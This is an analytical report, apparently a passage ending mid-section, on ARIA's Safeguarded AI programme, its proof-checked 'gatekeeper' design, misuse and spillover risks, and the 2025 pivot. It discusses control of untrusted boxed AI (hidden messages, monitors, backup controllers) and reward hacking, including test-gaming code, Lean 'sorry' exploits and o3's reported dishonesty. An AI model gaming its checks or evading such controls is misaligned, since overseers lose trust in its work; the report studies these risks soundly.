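# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the dual-use problem of AI theorem proving

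## The 2024 design: AI that may act only with a checked proof of safety

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds research it thinks would not otherwise happen. The programme's original aim was to let powerful AI act in the world only where a machine-checked proof shows that the harm it can do is limited. The programme has a budget of £59 million, started in mid-2024 and is due to end at the close of 2027. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed it and was its first director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, he co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter before joining, and has spent five years on how mathematics could make AI trustworthy.

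To build this, ARIA needed AI that is good at describing the world in mathematics and at finding proofs. Both skills are dual-use, meaning they can serve protection or harm. When an AI tries and fails to prove that a program has no security flaws, it will sometimes have found one. Better machine reasoning may also carry over to AI in general, so a safety programme could speed up the technology it set out to make safe. How much of that risk is worth taking depends on what the proofs could deliver, which depends on the design.

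### From a forum post to a programme

The idea predates the programme. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which davidad posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2022, proposed splitting a powerful AI system into parts with separate jobs. One part learns a model of the world and collects what people want, another uses that model to plan, and a third acts in real time. He drew on the researcher Eric Drexler's "open agency model", which also separates specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution. By May 2023 others were planning an open-source prototype, described in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, though most of their projects covered only the early stages of agenda-setting and modelling.

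The plan rested on four hypotheses. The first was that people could understand a world-model (an explicit mathematical description of the environment) accurate enough for the task. The second was that they could formally specify features of the future that, if kept near zero, make catastrophe unlikely. The third was that checking an AI's behaviour against the world-model and these features would become feasible in time. The fourth was that the AI's task could be given a time limit, so that even a very capable system avoids locking the world into one course. davidad expected that if any of these failed, it would show before deployment and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is convincing for the third hypothesis, since nothing gets deployed without a proof, but less so for the first, because a world-model can look well understood and still leave out something that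 shows up only in use.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) turned the forum post into a programme thesis, the document in which an ARIA director sets out what a programme should show to be possible. The thesis first appeared in February 2024, and the next month Dalrymple marked the post as largely outdated. The post had imagined a top-level AI policy that might run for decades. The thesis has a nearer goal. By the end of the programme, AI should beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. Full deployment in that domain should be worth billions of pounds.

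*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) named the wider family of such plans "guaranteed safe AI". It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world-model, a safety specification (a formal statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour) and a verifier. Dalrymple's sixteen co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. These three and Dalrymple trace the paper to the Bletchley summit on AI safety, where they realised how similar their agendas were.

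The thesis and the paper contain the same criticism of testing. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often the answers are unsafe. One unsafe answer proves that there is a problem, but if testers find none, they still know little about prompts that nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple wanted to establish that, for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most some stated percentage. Sampling alone cannot establish this for every condition, but a proof can, within the limits of its assumptions.

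### Why an untrusted AI may look for the proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as described in a model, meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows. Such proofs can be long and hard to find, and people make mistakes reading them, so engineers use a proof checker, a small, trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid, whoever or whatever produced it.

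A related idea is the proof certificate, which is data supplied with an answer that lets a simple program confirm the answer is correct. It may take a while to see that 8,633 is not prime, but anyone given the certificate "89 × 97" can confirm it with one multiplication, no matter how the factors were found.

The whole design depends on this asymmetry between finding and checking. As davidad puts it, the AI's heuristics can affect only the checker's "computational cost and not its correctness". A confused or even hostile AI can waste time or fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a false proof past a sound checker. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker takes a few hundred lines of code. People have to understand that code, but not the AI or its proof.

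A small example shows both the strength of this and its limit. Let x be the number of degrees by which a cold store is off its target temperature. Every minute the controller removes a tenth of the error, while disturbances w (an open door, a warm delivery) push the temperature up or down by at most one degree. The next value is

x' = 0.9x + w, with |w| ≤ 1.

Suppose an AI offers the range |x| ≤ 10 as a certificate, claiming that the error never leaves this range once it is inside. In the worst case, the next error is 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Any value in the range therefore leads to another value in the range, and by induction the error stays there. If the goods spoil only when the temperature is more than 12 degrees off, the store is provably safe. If the AI had offered |x| ≤ 8, the same check would have failed, because 0.9 × 8 + 1 = 8.2, which is outside the range.

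If the real disturbances reach 1.5, the proof is still valid, because it covers only disturbances of up to 1. But the error can grow from 10 to 10.5, then to 10.95, pass 12 at the fifth step and approach 15, where 0.9 × 15 + 1.5 = 15. The goods can then spoil even though the checker worked correctly.

This gap is more worrying when the AI is good at finding proofs. A commenter on davidad's post pointed out that any system able to find the desired policy puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. Such a system cannot forge a proof, but it might find a policy that satisfies the theorem as written and still does damage that the theorem doesn't rule out. People therefore have to trust the world-model and the specification instead of the AI.

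### The gatekeeper, step by step

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) presents the gatekeeper as a targeted AI that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents. In the thesis, "gatekeeper" refers to a whole workflow, in which the checker, which is not an AI, gives the verdict. The workflow starts by adapting several copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

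1. Some copies help experts to write the world-model. They extract data and equations from scientific papers and measurements, discuss them with the experts and propose changes, much as programmers propose changes to shared code. Another copy helps people to turn their judgements about risk and benefit into a specification.
2. People audit every change to the model and the specification before it counts.
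3. A training process adapts a further copy to the job itself, dispatching power for instance. It favours versions whose behaviour is easy to verify.
4. AI searches for a proof that this system meets the specification from every starting condition the world-model allows.
5. The checker examines the proof. If it accepts, the system may go into use. If it rejects, it returns a counterexample or an error message, and the search or the training continues.
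6. During operation, software monitors whether events still fit the world-model, and a simpler backup controller stands ready.

Dalrymple limited the AI copies that help with modelling to roughly human level, but allowed "potentially strongly superhuman" AI in the part of the workflow that includes the proof search and the final system. The difference makes sense because people have to understand what the modelling assistants propose, while a program can check a proof that no person could follow.

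In one arrangement that Dalrymple describes, a fast verifier runs before every action and must confirm that the backup controller could still return the system to a safe state afterwards. If it cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over at once. The check on the previous action already guarantees that the backup can recover from the current state, so the safety of the whole system follows by induction, as in the cold store proof.

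That guarantee also depends on the model, which is why the monitor matters. In the cold store, w equals x' − 0.9x, so a program that logs the temperature can detect a disturbance of 1.5 after one step, when the error is at most 10.5 and the goods are still sound. Real systems are seldom so easy to monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues add that some systems, such as a self-driving car in traffic, cannot just switch off. In their driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

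What would a specification look like? Dalrymple gives a sample. The probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. In slightly simplified symbols:

P[ there is a person v such that Harmed(v, AI acts, ω) and not Harmed(v, AI does nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

ω stands for one way in which all the unknowns could turn out: the weather, equipment failures, what people decide to do. The formula compares two runs of the world-model under the same ω, one with the AI in control and one with the AI idle, and the probability is taken over all possible ω. An injury that would have happened anyway does not count against the AI, even if the AI could have prevented it, and people the AI saves do not count in its favour. Whether this is the right standard is a moral and political choice. Most of the difficulty is in defining "Harmed" in terms of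 the model.

### The three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and gave each a sceptical claim to refute.

| Area | Parts in the first 2024 plan | Claim to refute |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 Scaffolding | TA1.1 Theory; TA1.2 Backend; TA1.3 Human-computer interface | Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. |
| TA2 Machine Learning | TA2.1 World-modelling; TA2.2 Proof search; TA2.3 Training for certifiable machine learning; TA2.4 Sociotechnical gate | Even with such a specification, training an AI that provably meets it would not be economically competitive. |
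| TA3 Applications | Two to four full teams, each in its own field, after a broader first phase | Even if such AI existed, hardly anyone would use it, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. |

TA1 Scaffolding was to supply the languages for models, specifications and certificates, the software that stores and checks them, and an interface for experts who are not mathematicians. The languages had to connect models from different fields, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model could change demand in a power grid model. They also had to express both Bayesian uncertainty, where modellers can put probabilities on what they do not know, and Knightian uncertainty, where they can only give a range, as with the disturbances in the cold store. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages list 22 projects under TA1.1 Theory, which together are meant to produce a single definition of these languages,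 about as long as a dissertation.

AI theorem proving was part of TA2 (Machine Learning). TA2 would count as successful if it produced a learned controller that, in simulation, had proven bounds on its failures and better performance and resilience than uncertified controllers. ARIA planned to house TA2 in one institution under strict secrecy rules, but cancelled it in November 2025.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI need not be dangerous to be good at finding proofs. They describe an agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover, learns only mathematics and computer science, and never encounters an action that affects the outside world. Such an agent would have little chance to seek power. The argument has some force against accidents but much less against misuse, since a person can act on what the agent proves. Their recipe for building an expert prover also starts with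 broader systems, using language models at "ASL-3" to read and translate the mathematical literature. On the scale they borrow from the AI company Anthropic, this level covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. In the 2024 thesis, TA2.2 adapts frontier models, which are also much broader than a narrow prover.

Later in 2024, Dalrymple revised *Safeguarded AI*. He moved the sociotechnical work, the procedures by which affected people decide which risks are acceptable, from TA2 Machine Learning to a new TA1.4. He replaced the rest of TA2 with four objectives: modelling the world, reasoning coherently about the model, producing safety guarantees, and training controllers and their backups. He also changed the subtitle from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design".

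The plan itself changed along with its subtitle. The revised version still accepts proven upper bounds on the chance of harm, but it also accepts estimates that converge on the correct value only as computing time grows without limit, provided that the method searches for worst cases. Dalrymple explained that he was unsure whether AI could find full certificates for the systems he had in mind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, and the revised plan covers levels 7 to 9, while Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. At level 7, a user who stops the computation after an hour does not know how far off the estimate still is. A small checker can confirm that the computation ran correctly, but this does not establish that the system is safe.

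TA3 Applications was to end with an organisation running such a system in production. Dalrymple looked for fields that scientists already understand in principle, whose behaviour does not change drastically with small changes in starting conditions, and where AI's unreliability prevents its use. The candidates included energy, telecommunications, supply chains and clinical trials.

### A guarantee is only as good as its world-model

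The cold store example already illustrates the main technical objection, which is that proofs hold for systems of symbols and not for the world. Andrew Dickson (2024) argued this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from August of that year. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to make sure that bugs in the lander's software would not cause it to fail. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites one analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect verification of the code would leave the other 80%.

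He thought the gap was far wider for the threats that worry people most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. He added that nobody could measure the starting state of such a model accurately enough, and that a buyer of a "proven" machine could not easily tell whether the proof describes the machine they received.

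Dickson took the advocates to be promising failure rates of effectively zero, but the thesis asks for an upper limit, such as 1 in 10,000. A comment on the post objected that the DNA proposal was only for a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose that machine, which would not require simulating bodies. But they also propose an AI that keeps the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence below a set bound, using a model that links molecular structure to disease, and Dickson's objection to that proposal still holds.

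Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general point three months before he made it, and gave three replies. First, a world-model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula is correct, but long runs require a very small ε. With an error chance of one in a million per step and ten thousand steps, it allows a failure about 1% of the time, a hundred times the limit in the sample specification. Modellers can also make the model allow for more possibilities, for instance by requiring safety under every pattern of human behaviour in a large set, but this makes the system less useful. If the modellers of the cold store had allowed for disturbances of 1.5, the smallest range that certifies itself would have been |x| ≤ 15, and the controller would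 have failed its specification.

Their second reply is that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require sufficiently accurate world-models to be possible. This may well be true of some model, perhaps one inside the AI, but the gatekeeper needs a model that people can read and audit. The same paper concedes that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and readable.

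The third reply seems to me the strongest one.

Every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world. The gatekeeper has an advantage over methods that leave theirs hidden, because its world-model makes them explicit and outsiders can dispute them, but they may still be false. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in an October talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly supports formal verification as one approach among several, but thinks that many papers claim too much for it. Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as director, accepted much of this in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of the thesis. She wrote that as verification scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system they are dealing with.

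The objection is stronger in some fields than in others. The criteria for TA3 Applications already exclude most of Dickson's hard cases, since a power grid is far better understood than a human body. The objection is weakest for software. When Dalrymple and colleagues discuss translating a program from C into Rust, the world-model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do.

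Dickson also granted that AI would probably help with finding proofs, and doubted only that it would help as much with modelling and specification. If he was right, AI theorem proving would improve well before anyone could build the world-models that the gatekeeper needs for physical systems. Any gain in dangerous capability would then come before much of the promised safety.

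## 2024 to mid-2025: why ARIA funded the work and how it planned to prevent misuse

Dalrymple argued that provable AI safety was the kind of neglected research that ARIA exists to fund. Most people working on the risks of frontier models took the models as given and tried to make them behave better. Besides evaluations, they relied on red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can. Red-teaming is slow and, like an evaluation, covers only the cases that somebody tries. Once a model is public, users can also write programs that call it repeatedly and feed its answers back in, which puts it in situations that no tester thought of. Hardly anyone was working on quantitative guarantees. Most researchers in the field considered them impossible, or too slow and limited to compete with using a frontier model directly.

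Dalrymple wanted to change that opinion with a working example. When ARIA (2024) announced the first funding call, its chief executive at the time, Ilan Gur, said that a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety". More ambitiously, Dalrymple hoped that companies and governments might agree to take the safe route together if they came to believe that it would take less than 15 years and would meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could earn. He supported this with a small game-theory model, which also shows how many conditions would have to be met.

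### A race between two players

Two players, who could be companies or countries, each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI. A player who chooses the safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the period of acute danger is over. One player then wins the race. If both made the same choice, their chances are even, but a safe player beats a mainstream one only 5% of the time. If there is an accident, both players get 0. If a player wins with mainstream AI and it turns out well, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.1.

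The safe design costs time. Dalrymple supposes that after a successful programme the restricted period would last T = 10 years, during which safe systems earn a share α₀ = 16.9% of what mainstream AI would. He discounts later income at 5.33% a year, the US federal funds rate when he was writing. The safe design then keeps this fraction of mainstream AI's long-run value:

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ ≈ 0.66, with γ = 1/1.0533.

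He also assumes that a safe winner would share, so that the loser gets at least 99% of what the winner gets.

Dalrymple sets the accident risk at 0.6% for the safe design and 50% for mainstream AI. A player who goes mainstream against a safe rival wins 95% of the time and then receives a payoff of 1 if there is no accident. In the other 5% of cases, the rival's safe design wins and the player receives a share of the payoff, which adds 0.033. The player's expected payoff is therefore 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.033 ≈ 0.51. The other payoffs are calculated the same way. The right-hand column of the table and the thresholds after it are this report's own calculations from Dalrymple's inputs.

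| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if mainstream risk is 50% | Payoff if mainstream risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Mainstream | Safe | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Safe | Mainstream | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Mainstream | Mainstream | 0.28 | 0.44 |

At 50% the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, because a player who switches alone does worse in either case. If both choose the safe design, switching to mainstream lowers a player's payoff from 0.66 to 0.51. If both choose mainstream, switching to safe lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08. Both players prefer the safe outcome, but moving there from mainstream requires both to switch. Choosing safe makes sense only for a player who is at least 57% confident that the rival will too, so a player who has no idea what the rival will do does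 better on average with mainstream.

If only the mainstream risk q varies, going mainstream against a safe rival yields 0.95(1 − q) + 0.033, which exceeds the 0.66 from mutual safety once q falls below about 34%. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. In the column for 20%, mainstream is the better choice whether the rival is safe (0.79 against 0.66) or mainstream (0.44 against 0.11), yet if both choose it they get 0.44 each instead of 0.66. To make cooperation stable, the players would need both a successful demonstration and a treaty or some other way to punish defection.

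A lot therefore depends on the 50%, which Dalrymple did not estimate. He calls it "minimally confident" because, with only two possible outcomes, an even split can never be very far from the true odds. That is a fair way to express ignorance, but players act on their own opinions, and a company building mainstream AI presumably puts the risk well below a third. Dalrymple does chart how the payoffs change with the risk, though the chart discounts the future at 1% a year. At that rate the threshold is only about 9%, and cooperation looks much more robust than it does at the rate he uses for his main result.

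Beliefs about the safe route matter too. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple describes players who currently expect it to take 30 years and earn 3% of mainstream returns. Given those beliefs, mutual safety (0.23) is worse than a mutual race (0.28), so nobody wants an agreement. After a success they would expect 13 years and 6%, still more pessimistic than the 10 years and 16.9% he thinks are correct. With 13 years and 6%, the threshold rises from 34% to about 47%, just below his 50%.

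The argument also depends heavily on the assumption about sharing. If the loser of a safe race kept less than about half of what the winner got, defecting would be the better choice even at 50% risk. Dalrymple includes the 99% figure in his definition of a safe design and does not argue for it. The accident risk of the safe design matters much less, since it could rise from 0.6% to about 24% before defecting became the better choice. Dickson's doubts about world-models therefore do little to weaken this argument, however serious they are for the gatekeeper itself.

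The model has no input for when mainstream AI arrives, so every number in the table would stay the same even if the programme brought that date forward by two years. The model gives a reason to want the programme to succeed, but it can't show whether that benefit would outweigh the harm of speeding up AI.

### Open tools and secret models

Dalrymple was more explicit about misuse. A method for building AI that provably meets any specification also works for a harmful specification, and a malicious user could then rely on the proof that the system will do what they specified. He responded by treating the programme's technical areas differently from one another.

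TA1 Scaffolding was to be public by default, with open-source code, open-access papers, and no patents unless the holder pledged not to use them aggressively. This would help ideas spread. It also served his longer-term vision of rival powers using the TA1 Scaffolding platform to check certificates from each other's AI systems, which would be harder if different parties held proprietary rights to parts of the platform.

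For TA2 Machine Learning he wanted a secure environment with strict non-disclosure agreements and rules about staff devices. The secrecy would cover the trained weights and even "most concrete algorithmic ideas", and he thought most inventions should stay trade secrets. He reasoned that success would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents, so in the first instance the results "must not proliferate irreversibly". Starting closed was sensible because the organisation could publish a proof-finding model later, but nobody could recall one that had leaked.

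Dalrymple also warned that the people who write the specifications may leave out others whom the system affects. Secrecy does not address this danger and may make it worse, because outsiders cannot see what the insiders are deciding. His answer was the sociotechnical work that he later moved to TA1.4. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams in this area, from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy. ARIA also wanted TA1.4 to look for weaknesses in how the TA2 Machine Learning organisation decided what to deploy, release or publish.

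### The search for an organisation to trust

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, joined the programme in August 2024. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), he would give scientific and strategic advice across the programme, particularly on TA3 Applications and TA2 Machine Learning. His own "Cautious Scientist AI" agenda also sought efficient ways to get strong guarantees that an AI will not take harmful actions. In the same month, ARIA's *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) invited expressions of interest in running TA2 Machine Learning. ARIA made funding conditional on "highly robust governance mechanisms" that would tie the funded organisation's decisions to the interests of humanity.

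The competition opened in April 2025 with Dalrymple's call for proposals. In Phase 1, ARIA offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each the equivalent of one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months preparing a full bid. They could discuss their plans with Dalrymple and Bengio in at least two meetings of about 90 minutes. In Phase 2, a single winner would get £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to do all of TA2 Machine Learning in 2026 and 2027. For comparison, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice from early 2025, lists £14.2 million for the software and interfaces of TA1 Scaffolding, split between three to six teams.

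ARIA does not list the winners of the Phase 1 awards in its public record of the programme's technical areas. Its *Safeguarded AI* page gives only the maximum number of teams, which is five. Dalrymple's June 2025 call for Phase 2 mentions "a handful of teams" and adds that others could still apply.

ARIA wanted a non-profit based in the UK. It excluded for-profit companies and universities that would host the work directly, because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. A diverse board whose sole mission was to serve humanity would govern every decision to release models, code, algorithms or products. Even the TA3 Applications teams, who needed the results for their own products, would get them only after a review. Bidders had to explain how they would make their non-profit status as permanent as possible, and how they would stop inventions from leaving through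 a spin-off, a restructuring or an exclusive licence. For security, ARIA pointed them to a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights.

ARIA took the questions about the organisation seriously enough to allow bidders up to 40 pages for them, compared with 10 for the technical questions. It also reserved the right to fund nobody if no bid gave it enough confidence.

Some of the terms worked against each other. A leading AI company could not apply, but it could set up an affiliated non-profit that shared its brand and staff, took its money and signed licensing agreements with it, as long as the two had separate boards and legal structures. ARIA had practical reasons to allow this, since few others had the talent or the computing power, but it also created a legal way for new techniques to reach a frontier developer. The minimum budget was also small by the standards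 of frontier AI. It came to £21.6 million, including at least £3.6 million that bidders had to bring from other sources, and had to pay for top researchers, computing power and world-class security over two years.

The technical plan made the security terms necessary. In the April call, Dalrymple described the AI that would search for solutions and proofs as "unsafe to deploy directly". It would stay "securely boxed", and only its solutions would leave the box, along with certificates showing that each was correct and unique. Requiring uniqueness stops a hostile AI from choosing, among several solutions that meet the specification, a harmful one or one that carries a hidden message. The requirement doesn't help if somebody writes a bad specification whose only solution is harmful. Because the box restrains only the AI, the board and the security rules are the only restraints on the people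 who use it.

### Faster AI in general

The theses and calls list four risks: misuse, leaks, a race at the expense of safety, and specifications set by too few people. Spillover, meaning any gain in general or dangerous AI capability that results from work on theorem proving for verification, overlaps with these risks but is broader. If other developers adopt a better way of training models to find proofs, frontier models may improve sooner, even if nobody steals anything or intends harm.

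Neither version of the thesis describes faster progress in frontier reasoning as a risk of the programme, and neither do the two calls of 2025. Dalrymple comes closest in the revised thesis's section on international collaboration, where he hopes to avoid "undue incentives to race ahead at the expense of safety". But that hope is about developers' motives, not what spillover would enable them to build. In the calls, ARIA treated AI progress as something the programme could use. It asked bidders how they would exploit "increasingly automated AI R&D capabilities" to speed up their own research, and what results they expected after accounting for general AI progress, "assuming no slowdown".

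Others in the field had already acted on this worry. In 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture proposed building "predictably boundable systems", an aim similar to Dalrymple's. It left most of the technical details out of its proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, because it believed most other developers were racing to build AI that was as powerful and general as possible.

ARIA could reasonably have argued that the programme would mostly follow the frontier, because the grant was small and the plan was to adapt frontier models that others had already trained. The secrecy rules covered algorithmic ideas, so they would also have limited spillover as a side effect. Still, a review designed to catch misuse can miss spillover. For example, a board looking for misuse would probably approve a paper on better proof search that would help every AI company but be of no use to a criminal, and the calls included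 no instruction to look for anything else.

### Could the tools and the models have stayed apart?

In principle, a company can keep an AI model secret and still let others check it. Dalrymple pointed to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing why. A company could use one to convince a rival that its system meets an agreed specification without sharing the system, although this takes a lot of computation.

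The problem is that a good proof checker can also be used to train models to find proofs. Dalrymple wanted automated training programs to connect directly to the Backend, the open software of TA1.2, and learn from the counterexamples it returned. In the cold store, a model that proposed the range |x| ≤ 8 would get back the case that breaks it, x = 8 and w = 1. The model would then try a wider range, and the training program would reward it when an attempt passed. A model can learn this way over millions of problems without anyone marking its work. The TA2 Machine Learning organisation would have trained its models with this feedback in secret, but anyone else with a capable model and enough computing power could have downloaded the same software and done the same.

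Outsiders would have had to find their own problems, training methods and computing power, so secrecy would have given the organisation a head start, which would have lasted until others caught up. The timetable also tied the secret models closely to the open software. The TA2 Machine Learning organisation was to sign off the requirements for the open software in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in August or September 2027. It would then have been publishing updates to the tools its secret models used, and outsiders could have learned a good deal from new features about what the organisation needed them for.

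A bigger weakness was outside ARIA's control. The organisation could keep its own weights and methods secret, but it could not stop the makers of general frontier models from developing the same skills in another way and selling access to them. The plan made sense only while such skills were scarce. ARIA later acknowledged on its *Safeguarded AI* page that progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

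## November 2025: ARIA cancels the machine-learning work and offers its tools to AI companies

By the autumn of 2025, Dalrymple no longer expected such skills to stay scarce. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, he explained that every frontier model over the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. METR, a non-profit that tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, had also measured results above his expectations for four or five models in a row.

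ARIA was then close to choosing the organisation that would get £18 million for TA2 Machine Learning. Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably choose none of the bidders. A team dedicated to these skills had become much less valuable, because he expected many of them "to come online soon by default". He was not criticising the bids themselves. The chief technology officer suggested stopping at once. Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible so late in the process, but he quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, the chief executive. Since Dalrymple's June call had set a deadline of 1 October, they probably made the decision some weeks before the interview appeared.

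The forecast went further than METR's evidence. Skill at long software tasks is a fair guide to skill at finding proofs, because writing a machine-checked proof is much like programming. But TA2 Machine Learning was also supposed to produce AI that helps experts model a power grid or a clinical trial, and skill at software tasks is a weaker guide to that.

Ammann's 2026 thesis confirms that the £18 million went to TA1, the open tools. Dalrymple wanted the tools to cover much more than the control of physical systems, including software and hardware verification, auditable systems of many AI agents, and less formal knowledge.

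### From secret models to an open offer

Five months before the interview, ARIA was still asking bidders for strict secrecy. In the interview, Dalrymple said ARIA would publish its toolkit "so frontier AI labs can use it to advance formal reasoning capabilities". He called this a win-win. Companies want hard new tasks for training their models, and models that are better at proofs would make ARIA's tools more useful.

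ARIA's secrecy rule had never covered the tools, so offering them to AI companies did not technically break it. But the decision changed who would train the proof-finding AI, and under what conditions. Companies could build the same skill into general models and sell access to them, instead of keeping it confined. The planned review board was dropped along with the organisation, and an open-source licence gives ARIA little say over what a company does with the tools.

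ARIA's observation that high-risk dual-use AI was already openly available is a good reason to stop paying for secrecy, but a weaker reason to help the companies improve their models. Dalrymple had a separate argument for helping them, about the kind of feedback that models get in training.

### A training signal that is hard to cheat

Companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model can score well without doing the task, the training can reinforce that behaviour instead, which researchers call reward hacking.

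Suppose the task is to write a function f(a, b) that returns the larger of two whole numbers, and the scoring program tests it on (2, 5), (7, 3) and (4, 4). A model could write a function that returns 5 if a is 2, 7 if a is 7, and 4 in all other cases. The function passes every test and is useless. Now suppose the model must instead prove that, for all whole numbers a and b,

f(a, b) ≥ a and f(a, b) ≥ b.

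The useless function returns 4 for (10, 1), so the statement is false and a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. Dalrymple argued that a proof checker's feedback is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases.

But this specification is too weak. The function |a| + |b| provably satisfies it for all whole numbers, and the proof is easy, yet the function returns 7 for 2 and 5. A model that found this function would get the full reward for a wrong program. Adding the requirement that f(a, b) equals a or b fixes the specification. Here the ordinary test on (2, 5) would also have caught the mistake, so some tests are worth keeping as a check on the specification.

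The missing condition is easy to see in a function this small, but an operating system's specification may need thousands of conditions and lack only one. Ammann's remark that trust increasingly depends on the specifications also applies to training, where a model may get millions of chances to find such a gap by accident.

The people who set up the checker can also make mistakes. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof and lets the unfinished file compile. A training program that rewarded every file that compiled would teach models to write "sorry". This mistake is easy to prevent, but nobody has a general method for checking whether a specification omits something people care about.

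Dalrymple later became wary of this kind of training. In July 2026 he appeared on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and the notes to the episode, *Alignment with Awakening*, quote his advice to AI companies: "Do not do RLVR" (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). A proof checker's verdict is one of the clearest examples of a verifiable reward. He blamed too much training of this kind for the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model. His main concern was models that learn to game their verifiers, so he could consistently make an exception for proof checkers, though it would hold only where the specifications are good.

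### How better provers could speed up AI in general

Much of the case that ARIA's offer could cause spillover rests on the advantages that supporters claim for formal proof. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), for instance, presents Lean as a place where models can explore freely and train on a large scale with completely reliable feedback, and describes a prover trained this way.

A checker doesn't supply the problems, though. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which describes another prover, addresses this by generating artificial problems of increasing difficulty. Dalrymple offered companies tools and worked examples, such as the verification of a firewall or a cryptographic protocol. Ammann's thesis also includes plans for a checker that runs many checks in parallel, possibly on the same machines as the AI model, so that AI agents can quickly propose a step, have it checked and try again. This would also reduce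 the computing needed to produce training rewards.

Spillover could also happen because skills transfer between tasks. A model that learns to keep track of hundreds of conditions in a proof may get better at programming, planning or science, including the parts that help an attacker.

Safeguarded AI could also increase AI companies' income. Ammann writes that organisations fail to adopt useful AI because they cannot trust it. In its June 2025 call, ARIA told leading AI companies that setting up a non-profit for TA2 Machine Learning would expand the market for their AI into several kinds of critical infrastructure. This is a benefit, as ARIA says, but a company can spend the income from safe products on training more powerful general models. The effect is probably small, because Ammann is looking for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year and the leading companies already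 spend far more than that.

If companies will develop the skills by default, as Dalrymple forecast, ARIA changes little by helping them. But he also said the tools could be "invaluable" to those companies, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. If the tools make little difference to training, they bring little risk, but the companies also gain little from them.

He could answer that the tools would change the direction of AI progress more than its speed. Companies will train their models anyway, and a model rewarded for provably correct code may be more reliable than one rewarded for passing tests. This argument holds if proof tasks replace other training tasks, but Dalrymple's remark about companies' demand for new tasks suggests they would add proof tasks to the existing ones. In that case, models would become more reliable, but progress would also speed up.

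Another reply is that provers may stay narrow, like the agent confined to mathematics and computer science that Dalrymple and his co-authors imagined in 2024. That reply doesn't apply to the new offer, because frontier companies would be training general models.

### Does skill at mathematics spread?

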